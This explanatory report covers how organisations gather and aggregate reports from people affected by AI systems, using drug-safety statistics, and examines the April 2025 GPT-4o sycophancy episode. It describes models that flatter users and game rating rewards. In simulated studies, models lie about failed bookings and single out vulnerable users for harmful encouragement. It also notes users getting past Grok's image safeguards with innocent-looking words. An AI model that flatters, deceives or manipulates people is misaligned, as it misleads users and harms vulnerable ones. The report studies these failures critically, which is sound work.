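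Playboy's notice, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, lists what a valid removal request must contain: a signature, enough information to find the picture, a statement that it was published without consent, and contact details. A representative may send the request. The list does not require the person pictured to use the site or know how the picture was made, so the process avoids two of the main weaknesses of a report button.

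Removal under the Act still depends on the person finding the picture. Most of the requests that Reuters tallied disappeared from X within 90 minutes, and someone who hears about an image later may have no link to give. The duty to remove copies doesn't clearly cover new variations on the same photograph, which take seconds to make. The Act also defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it.

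When the duty began, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The letters suggest that the agency was watching for platforms without a proper process, but they are little evidence of how quickly platforms remove pictures. Judging that requires the number of valid requests and the share that platforms meet within 48 hours. Even if platforms met every valid request on time, the image generator would stay the same unless somebody told its developer about the pattern of requests.

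### Routes that do not require an account

An organisation can open its complaint route to everyone fairly cheaply. A hospital could print a phone number on each visit summary, with a line saying that software drafted the notes. A bank could do the same on its refusal letters. The organisation should accept reports from relatives and charities and keep them private. It should not ask people to identify the AI, because a patient who says "my record is wrong" has given staff enough to start checking.

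As with support tickets, a receptionist or branch employee may correct the record without logging that the system may be at fault. Replying to people who report problems also matters here. Ofcom (2026) reported in May that organisations that had alerted X to suspected hate and terrorist content did not know whether X had received their reports or acted on them.

An organisation can consult affected people before anyone has noticed a problem. A *standing panel* is a fixed group that meets regularly. Its members get to know the system, and at each meeting they can ask what happened to their last recommendations. Over time they may start to think like insiders, so it makes sense to replace some of them every year. A *community consultation* is usually a single exercise with more people, held before a major change or after a new kind of complaint. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose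 AI mentions dialogue with affected stakeholders.

A panel or consultation cannot reliably establish how a system behaves from a description alone. NIST suggests documenting how far affected people can test the system themselves. For the transcription tool, panel members could act out appointments in their own accents and languages and compare the tool's notes with what they said.

### Red teaming by members of the community

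Community red teaming recruits people for what they know about a language, a place or a group. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, a US non-profit, ran an exercise of this kind in late 2024 and published the results in February 2025 as the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Fifty-four specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as language and culture, tested four language models in person, and more than 300 people took part online. Participants worked in English and regional languages, looking for cultural stereotypes in the models' answers.

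Gender stereotypes were the most common bias found, and the models produced stereotypes more readily in the regional languages than in English. A developer that tested only in English would have underestimated the problem. Participants could also recognise a stereotype about their own country that an outsider might have read as a neutral description.

But the in-person participants were specialists chosen by the organisers, and may have little in common with the people such stereotypes harm most. Dai and colleagues similarly criticise red teaming in general for usually drawing on predefined groups instead of everyone affected.

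Local knowledge might also have helped with Grok. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that users got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". People who follow the forums where such tricks spread could have supplied them as test prompts. But an organisation should not expect people who have been targets of abuse to do this work, because they would have to look at more of the same material.

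### Data gathered by the affected group

A group can also collect its own evidence without waiting for the company to ask. In 2020 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, an extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The volunteers used YouTube but could not see the recommendation system's records, and the extension let outsiders collect some of the missing data. For its 2021 report, *YouTube Regrets*, Mozilla had 37,380 volunteers and received 3,362 reports from 91 countries. YouTube's system had recommended 71% of the reported videos. The rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language.

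The volunteers chose to join and decided for themselves what counted as a regret, so the 71% does not measure how often YouTube recommends bad videos. Mozilla's 2022 follow-up, *Does This Button Work?*, used a stronger design. The extension added a button for rejecting a video and randomly assigned volunteers to groups. Depending on the group, clicking the button sent YouTube a different feedback signal or none. Mozilla compared how many similar videos YouTube went on to recommend. With 22,722 participants, it found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

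YouTube disputed Mozilla's conclusions. It had removed almost 200 of the videos in the first study by the time the report came out. But YouTube regularly removes videos, and nothing links these removals to the volunteers' reports. RegretsReporter produced good evidence about YouTube's feedback controls but led to no clear change in them.

FairFare, a tool that researchers built with a union of ride-hailing drivers in Colorado, had more effect (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, *FairFare*, 2025). Drivers see what they earn from a trip but often not what the passenger paid, so they can't tell what share the platform keeps. The tool estimated that share from trip records that drivers contributed. Over 18 months it gathered data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers.

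Organisers used the results to campaign for a Colorado law, passed in 2024, that requires ride-hailing companies to disclose more about their fares and operations. In interviews, they said FairFare had helped shape the bill's wording and get it passed. The organisers had an interest in crediting FairFare, and the 45 volunteers were not a representative sample of Colorado's drivers. But unlike Mozilla's volunteers, the drivers had a union with clear demands and a legislature that could make the companies comply.

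### When consultation is for show

An organisation can consult people and then do what it had already planned. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) call this *participation washing*. They warn that a company can gain free labour and a reputation for listening while participants gain no influence. A consultation can even be worse for people than none at all if the company later cites it to dismiss their complaints.

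One remedy is to pay participants. NIST suggests following the usual rules for research on people, including informed consent and compensation. Payment is fair, and it lets people who could not afford an unpaid day take part. But a company can pay a panel well and still ignore it, and none of the cases here tests whether payment leads to better findings or more changes.

Organisations can also publish each recommendation with their decision, the reason and the date of any change, so that outsiders can see whether the advice had any effect. The published information has to be specific enough to check, and X's claim to have halved violations was not. X's commitments to Ofcom on hate and terrorist content were easier to check. In May 2026 it agreed to targets for reviewing users' reports and to sending Ofcom performance data every quarter. The first set of data showed that X had met the targets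 for speed. The targets improved the part of the process that they measured, but Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled the content itself.

The strongest remedy is to give the affected group a formal say. A panel might have the right to a written answer from a named executive, or to delay a release until the company has investigated a serious objection. No company in these cases gave affected people such a right. The groups that warned about Grok in 2025 could not require a reply, and the drivers in Colorado obtained their disclosures through legislation. These are only a few cases, and disputes that reach the press or a legislature are more likely to involve companies that did not listen. Still, an organisation that wants its panel to have influence should decide before the first meeting which decisions the panel can delay and who must answer it.

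## When do many separate reports show a fault in the system?

A single report that a chatbot told someone to stop taking their medication could describe a fluke, a misunderstanding or a serious fault. Fifty such reports look worse, but the number may have grown because the service gained users, the company made the report button bigger or a newspaper ran a story. Drug-safety agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

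### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues use the term *aggregated individual reporting* for an arrangement in which people affected by a specific AI system report their experiences with it, and an organisation combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves. The organisation also decides which results should lead to which actions. For example, a hospital might decide to warn its clinicians and notify the company that makes its transcription tool if reports show the tool repeatedly getting medication schedules wrong.

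Most existing arrangements lack at least one of these parts. The AI Incident Database collects news events about any AI system, so its entries together don't describe any single system. Bug bounty staff usually fix reported problems one at a time. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public arrangement for AI in mainstream use that had all three parts.

It matters who reviews the reports. A developer knows when it released each update, can pull more data from its logs and can change the model. But it can also define the review so narrowly that it excludes awkward reports, or ignore the results without telling anyone. A customer such as a hospital can't change the model, but it can change how staff use the product and press the supplier for improvements.

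An outside body, such as a charity or a regulator, often has only the reports. It may not know how many people used the system or when an update came out, and it has to rely on publicity or legal pressure to get anything changed. Charities may also run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that checked couriers' pay and no longer exists.

### Two ways to handle complaints

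The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints from the public about banks and lenders and passes each one to the company concerned, which has to respond to the customer. The bureau designed this process around individual complaints. Academics who analysed the complaints together found several troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came out of patterns in the bureau's database.

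Two US health agencies, the CDC and the FDA, have run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) since 1990. Patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers use it to report health problems that follow a vaccination, even if they are unsure whether the vaccine was responsible. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025), VAERS staff follow up some of the serious reports and few of the others. Analysts look for a health problem that people report unusually often with one vaccine. They call such a pattern a *signal*, meaning a reason to investigate.

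In 2026 the FDA began displaying VAERS data alongside reports on drugs and other products in a combined database. The rules for reporting to VAERS have not changed, according to *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* by the Association of Immunization Managers.

Vaccines, like AI, need such a system because tests before release are too small. The Annenberg report gives the example of a trial with 20,000 people in each group. For a health problem that normally affects 1 person in 10,000, the trial could reliably detect only an increase of more than sevenfold.

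Some harms fall mainly on one group of people. In early 2021, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. At first, people discussed the risk to vaccinated people in general, but later analysis of VAERS reports showed that it was concentrated in young men.

An average can hide a harm concentrated in a small group of users. If 5% of a chatbot's users encounter a fault ten times as often as everyone else, the overall rate is only 45% higher than it would be without them. A team that tracks only the overall rate might mistake the increase for ordinary variation.

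### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug-safety analysts often look for signals with the *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares shares of reports instead of counts. Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and 60 of the next 2,000 reports are complaints that it encouraged someone to stop taking medication. Before the update, 30 of 6,000 reports were complaints of this kind.

| | Stopping medication | All other reports | Total | Share |
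|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the update | 60 (A) | 1,940 (B) | 2,000 | 3% |
| Before the update | 30 (C) | 5,970 (D) | 6,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is the share after the update divided by the share before it:

[A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)] = 3% / 0.5% = 6

In drug safety, the top row would be the drug under study and the bottom row other drugs.

A high ratio can be a matter of luck, so analysts add two more conditions. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a study of a dangerous reaction to psychiatric drugs, used a common set of thresholds: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports of the problem, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the update had made no difference. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more a little less than one time in 20. With N for the total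 number of reports, the study's formula is

χ² = N · (|AD − BC| − N/2)² / [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

For the chatbot this comes to about 82, so the case easily passes all three thresholds. If the company had received only 100 reports since the update, two of them about medication, the ratio would still be 4, but two reports would be too few to pass.

Other analysts use different thresholds. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, which used the EU's database, required at least three cases and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio that lay entirely above 1. The chatbot's interval runs from about 3.9 to 9.3. These thresholds are conventions from drug safety monitoring, and a company could reasonably choose lower ones for complaints about suicide and higher ones for complaints about tone.

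A company that screens hundreds of kinds of complaint will get some false alarms by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, kept the three usual thresholds and added a statistical correction for the number of comparisons.

Small counts also cause problems, so some analysts prefer a method called empirical Bayes for them. It starts with the number of medication reports expected after the update if the update made no difference. Since 90 of all 8,000 reports concern medication, we would expect 2,000 × 90 / 8,000 = 22.5 among the 2,000 reports after the update, but 60 arrived. The method then pulls the result towards "no difference", strongly when there are few reports and hardly at all when there are many. This reduces false alarms but also misses some real signals.

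All of these calculations depend on how staff count reports. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For the ratio, staff should count each affected person's report once, including any they have merged as duplicates.

### What distorts the ratio

Suppose the company makes its report button more prominent and reports of every kind triple. It would then have 180 medication reports among the 6,000 received after the update. The share would still be 3% and the ratio still 6, because multiplying A and B by the same number doesn't change A / (A + B). The same would happen if the number of users tripled.

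Raw counts of reports can mislead. A study cited by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that nearly half of all VAERS reports since 1990 were filed in 2021. Even reports of sunburn, toothache and strange dreams rose sharply that year, so someone who looked only at counts could have concluded that COVID-19 vaccines caused these problems.

Publicity about one complaint does distort the ratio. Suppose the update changed nothing, so that only 10 of the 2,000 later reports concern medication, the same 0.5% as before. Then a newspaper runs a story about chatbots and medication, and people who have had this problem become six times as likely to report it. The 10 reports become 60, the total becomes 2,050, and the ratio is 5.9, almost the same as in the original case, even though the update has no fault. Drug-safety researchers call this *stimulated reporting*.

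Staff can check for it by recalculating the ratio from reports that arrived before the story. They can also look at when the reported conversations took place, since a newspaper story should prompt some people to report conversations from before the update as well. Neither check helps much if the story appeared on the day of the release.

A surge in other complaints can hide a real signal. If the update also broke the login page and 8,000 people complained about that, the 60 medication reports would be only 0.6% of 10,000, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. Leaving technical faults out of the comparison solves this. An update that makes the chatbot worse at everything is harder to detect, because the ratios don't change if every kind of complaint rises by the same proportion. A company therefore also needs to watch reports per 1,000 conversations, even though publicity can affect that figure.

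A change in who uses a product can also raise the ratio. Heart attacks make up a larger share of reports for shingles vaccines than for childhood vaccines because the people who get shingles vaccines are older. If a company launches its chatbot in a pharmacy's app in the same week as an update, more of its users will be taking medication, and the ratio may rise for that reason alone.

Incentives can have a similar effect. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, October 2026) describes a US government plan to reimburse doctors who report suspected side effects of vaccines. If doctors then report more of the problems they see, and patients report as before, the mix of complaints in VAERS will shift without any change in the vaccines. A company that starts paying for reports of one kind of fault should expect a similar shift in the reports it receives.

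### A test for harm to one group

In the chatbot example, the ratio compares kinds of complaint. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether one group of people suffers more than others. The test runs while the reports are still coming in.

Suppose people over 60 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants. The test compares that share, μ₀, with the group's share of the complaints, μ. It asks whether μ is larger than μ₀ by more than a chosen factor β:

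μ > β · μ₀

With β set to 1.5, the test checks whether people over 60 file more than 15% of the complaints. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that they don't. The researchers test many groups at once, including combinations such as women over 60, so nobody has to guess in advance which group is at risk.

A group may file more complaints simply because its members are readier to complain. The researchers therefore need an assumption about reporting rates. Let ρ be the number of reports per case of harm in the whole population, and assume that the group's own figure is at most b times ρ. Then

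(rate of harm in the group) / (average rate of harm) = (μ / μ₀) · (ρ / ρ of the group) ≥ β / b

If a group files at least 1.75 times its proportionate share of the reports and over-reports by no more than 25%, its members suffer harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average person. But we can't tell from the reports whether 25% is the right limit. If the group might over-report by 75%, the same result is no evidence of extra harm.

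The test also needs a rule for when to stop. An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. If staff repeat it after every report and stop at the first positive result, they will get far more false alarms than the test's stated error rate implies. The version the researchers found most useful avoids this by treating the problem as a series of bets.

For each group, it starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the next report will come from that group. At the maximum stake in the bank example, a report from someone over 60 multiplies the money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the over-60s file exactly 15% of the reports, wins and losses balance on average:

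0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1

The money therefore doesn't tend to grow unless the group files more than 15% of the complaints. The chance that it ever reaches $290 by luck is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance that any of them does so by luck is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. So if the bank accepts a 10% risk of ever raising a false alarm, it can set the alarm at $290 and check as often as it likes. If the over-60s filed 30% of the complaints, the alarm would go off after about 80 reports at the maximum stake. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because the method starts with small bets and raises them as evidence builds up.

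The researchers tried the test on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, comparing 29 groups by age and sex. They set β to 2, to allow for the possibility that some groups could file mistaken reports at up to twice the average reporting rate. The test had flagged men aged 18 to 29 by 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With the stricter β of 3, it flagged the young men on 5 April.

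That is very early, but the researchers already knew which disease to look for. They also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine by multiplying separate figures for age and sex. Publicity is also a problem, because doctors who had read about myocarditis in young men were probably more likely to report it in that group. The limit on over-reporting has to be high enough to cover this.

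Mortgages were a harder case. The researchers used 2019 data on 183,000 applicants at three large US lenders and looked for groups whose members were often refused despite having low debts for their income. No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain about a refusal. In the second, everyone who was refused complained, and in the third, people with the worst finances complained most. The table covers 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, and gives averages over 100 random orderings of the reports.

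| Who complains most | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.2 | Actual risk in the flagged group (average = 1) | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.8 | Actual risk in the flagged group (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

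The groups the test flagged did face more unfair refusals, even when most complaints came from people whom a lender might reasonably have turned down. A faster, approximate version of the test was less reliable. In one setting it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it picked had an average risk of only 1.05, which means hardly any extra harm.

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait more than ten times as long. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which is statistically valid on the same data. Even so, a deployer that receives a few reports a month would wait many years to collect 400, so the test suits large systems or several deployers who pool their reports. When two groups suffer to the same degree, the test tends to flag the larger one first, so small minorities wait longest.

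The test also requires knowing the makeup of the whole population. US mortgage lenders have to publish data on their applicants, but a chatbot company may not know its users' age or ethnicity, and a charity that collects complaints about the company is even less likely to know them.

### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

Real feedback about an AI system is messier than mortgage data. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on the AI scribe from the previous section's hospital project, which drafts notes. Doctors in a large US hospital system could type a comment about each draft. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the tool in 50,123 appointments and left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 appointments.

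The researchers used software to sort the comments into clusters by meaning, much as Clio sorts conversations. They removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the rest again. The largest cluster, with 72 comments, covered misspelled drug names, wrong doses, and unclear instructions for gradually reducing a dose. Another 37 comments were about the tool attributing a statement to the wrong person or confusing who was in the room.

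In its first pass, the sorting software marked 148 comments as noise, although many of them clearly described safety problems. Anyone who uses such a tool should have a person read the comments it marks as noise.

The comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians, and one physician wrote 151 of them, almost a third. A cluster of 67 comments was about sleep medicine, and the researchers traced it mainly to a single sleep specialist. The cluster may only show that this specialist was especially diligent, not that the tool is especially bad at sleep medicine.

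The researchers then capped each physician at ten comments and sorted the comments again. A sleep cluster remained, with 13 comments, so at least two physicians must have contributed to it. Counting the physicians in each cluster as well as the comments would have shown this more directly.

The other 415 physicians left no comments. Some of them may have had no problems, but a doctor who spots an error can correct the note without reporting it, so their silence doesn't show that the tool was safe. The study is good evidence that medication errors occur, but it can't be used to tell whether they occur in 1 note in 1,000 or 1 in 20, and dividing 72 by 50,123 would not give the error rate. In a separate survey of 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes, some praised the accuracy of the notes while others described invented diagnoses and wrong vaccination records.

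### What reports cannot show

Calculating how common a harm is requires the number of cases and the number of people who could have been affected, and reports give neither. Some cases go unreported, and some reported cases didn't happen as described.

Multiplying every count by the same number doesn't correct for underreporting, because serious problems are reported much more often than minor ones. One study found that VAERS had captured between 13% and 76% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, depending on the vaccine. Some people who use VAERS data still multiply every count by 100, on the grounds that fewer than 1% of side effects are reported. The Annenberg Public Policy Center traces that figure to a general remark in a 2010 report, which covered side effects as minor as sore arms.

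If all 60 of the company's medication reports were accurate and the same range of reporting rates applied, the true number of cases could be between about 80 and 460. At the 2% rate from the earlier invented example, it would be 3,000. The ratio of cases to reports also changes with the kind of harm and over time, so a company can't measure it once and keep using it.

Timing also affects what people report. In VAERS data from the early 1990s, 45% of reported problems began on the day of vaccination and more than 90% within two weeks. People are more likely to connect a problem with a vaccine, and so to report it, when it starts soon afterward. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops over months, and few people would trace it to a particular update.

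Reports also can't establish a cause, because they lack a comparison group. Some people stop taking their medication without ever talking to a chatbot, and a person who did both may have already decided to stop and been looking for encouragement. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes a recent example from VAERS, in which reports of hepatitis after vaccination were more often serious for children than for adults. This finding could not show that any vaccine raised the risk, because the data did not include the number of doses given and doctors had not necessarily confirmed the hepatitis coded in the reports.

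US health agencies follow up signs of possible vaccine harm with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which holds the medical records of more than 10 million people. It includes people who never reported anything and some who were not vaccinated, so researchers can compare how often a health problem occurs with and without the vaccine. They can also compare how often it occurs in the weeks just after a vaccination and in later weeks in the same people.

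To investigate the medication reports, a developer can similarly draw random samples of conversations about medication from before and after the update, including unreported ones, and have pharmacists judge the answers without knowing which version produced them. The share of bad answers in each sample estimates how common the fault is. To test whether the update caused it, engineers can give the same questions to the old and new versions many times and compare the answers. Vaccine researchers can't do this, because they can't observe the same person both with and without the vaccine. But the comparison only tests the chatbot's answers. To learn whether users then stopped taking their medication, the developer would have to ask them or their doctors.

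## Can user feedback mislead? The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Organisations may rely on user ratings because they receive far more of them than written reports. In April 2025 OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT users to train a new version of its GPT-4o model and to judge whether to release it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them.

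OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the first "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller second post. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

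### The release and the rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases a version of GPT-4o with the internal name GG |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the next version, HH, to all users |
| 25–27 April | Users complain online while OpenAI monitors early use and feedback |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery |
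| 28–29 April | OpenAI restores GG, which takes about 24 hours |

By these dates, the detection delay was two or three days. Dai and colleagues place the update earlier, about a week before the rollback. Some of the early complaints may have been about the earlier version, GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG anyway because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Counted from GG's release, the delay was about a month, and the rollback did not fully remove the sycophancy.

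### What changed in training

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April 2025 update included changes to the use of feedback, to the chatbot's memory of users and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler internal finding, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The ratings were probably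 an important cause, but OpenAI has not published results that separate their effect from the effects of the other changes.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so the risk was known in the industry.

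OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version, HH, and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who received HH liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

The only warning in OpenAI's account came from expert testers, some of whom found the model slightly off. OpenAI wrote that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The employees' account is less favourable to the company. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the concern never became a formal objection.

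OpenAI then had to choose between good figures and a few people's impressions. It released HH because of positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

### How ratings can reward flattery

A rating records whether an answer pleased the user at the time, but any harm may come weeks later. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A small invented example shows how the weight given to ratings can change what a model learns. Let q be an answer's score from all other reward signals, u the chance of a thumbs up, and w the weight on ratings. The total reward is

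R = q + w · u

Suppose a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan. A frank answer has q = 0.8 and u = 0.5, and a flattering one has q = 0.6 and u = 0.8. The frank answer scores higher when w = 0.5 (1.05 to 1.00), but the flattering one scores higher when w = 1 (1.40 to 1.30). The two tie at w = 2/3, so a modest change in the weight can reverse which answer the training rewards more.

If the company then tests the new model by counting thumbs up, their share rises from 50% to 80% and the model looks much better. A larger test would give the same result with more confidence, because the problem is what the test measures.

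### Experiments with models trained on feedback

Meta has tried this kind of training on a live product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used people's heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

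| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so the model learned to say goodbye when users were not leaving. It also became more cheerful, and its safety score fell. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially vulnerable.

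Only about one answer in 1,000 received a heart, so a 28% increase meant about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The preferences of a few users in a few kinds of conversation had changed the chatbot's style for everyone. Across ten earlier model versions, predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with real ones. The prediction is therefore useful, but it is not an independent check on quality, because both figures measure hearts. Han and colleagues recommend combining it with separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They did not measure whether the model agreed with false claims, so the experiment shows that ratings can distort a model, but not that they caused sycophancy in this one.

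Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found worse behaviour in simulations. When a ticket booking failed, a model trained on simulated ratings learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error brought a thumbs down. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and give them that encouragement, while behaving normally with the rest.

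These models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. A company could therefore add a sycophancy test, as OpenAI promised to do, and still miss harm to a small group. However, other AI models played the users, and the users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible. Gullible real users would probably be harder to identify.

Two studies from late 2026 disagree somewhat on how far people's preferences explain sycophancy in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets in which people chose between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points. In a dataset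 designed to study diverse values, with annotators from five countries, it was −2.3 points. The datasets contain different conversations, but the contrast suggests that how much feedback favors agreeable answers depends a great deal on whom a company asks and how.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was there before the models learned from preferences. That stage raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. They object that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers, who choose the training data, to users. Their result may help to explain why versions before HH were also sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about HH itself, because none of the three models had a later update that added an extra signal from a live product's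 ratings.

### Why written complaints exposed the fault

According to Dai and colleagues, users complained that HH encouraged people to stop taking medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Some deliberately provoked it with absurd prompts. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

When users posted such answers, people who had not been flattered also saw them. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, but a stranger reading the screenshot has no reason to. That may be why the same behaviour did well in the A/B test and badly on social media.

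Likes and reposts on X helped show that many people had the same complaint. Dai and colleagues see this as an informal substitute for aggregating individual reports, and a lucky one, because the sycophancy was widespread, easy to demonstrate and often funny.

### The slower response to users in distress

In March 2025, before HH existed, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many conversations were disturbing.

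In Reddit threads, users and their relatives also described severe delusions, some of which had gone on for weeks. A rollback could not solve this problem, which seemed to develop over long periods of use and had begun before the April update. Dai and colleagues suggest that the form of the reports also mattered, because individual stories in Reddit threads and magazine features are less persuasive evidence of a fault in the system than a flood of similar posts.

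Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Like the reports in the previous section, these cases can't show how common such crises are or whether ChatGPT caused them.

One earlier warning came around 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that the company's technology sometimes gave disturbing guidance when asked about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later followed 981 people for a month as they used ChatGPT. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may also have used it more.

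Most of OpenAI's public response came from August 2025 onwards, after the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and said that GPT-5, its new default model, gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan that included parental controls and sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer.

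### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI published its first figures on the scale of the problem on 27 October, seven months after the emails, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The third column below applies these figures to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
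|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers should not be added. To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing such conversations, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and measured how often the signs appeared in a sample of real conversations.

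Small detection errors matter because these conditions are so rare. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detection system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 0.04% of users and wrongly flag about 0.03%, for a total of 0.07%. More than 40% of those flagged would be false alarms, and the system would still miss a fifth of the real cases. OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases and warned that its estimates might change materially, but it gave no error rates. Its figures also count people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

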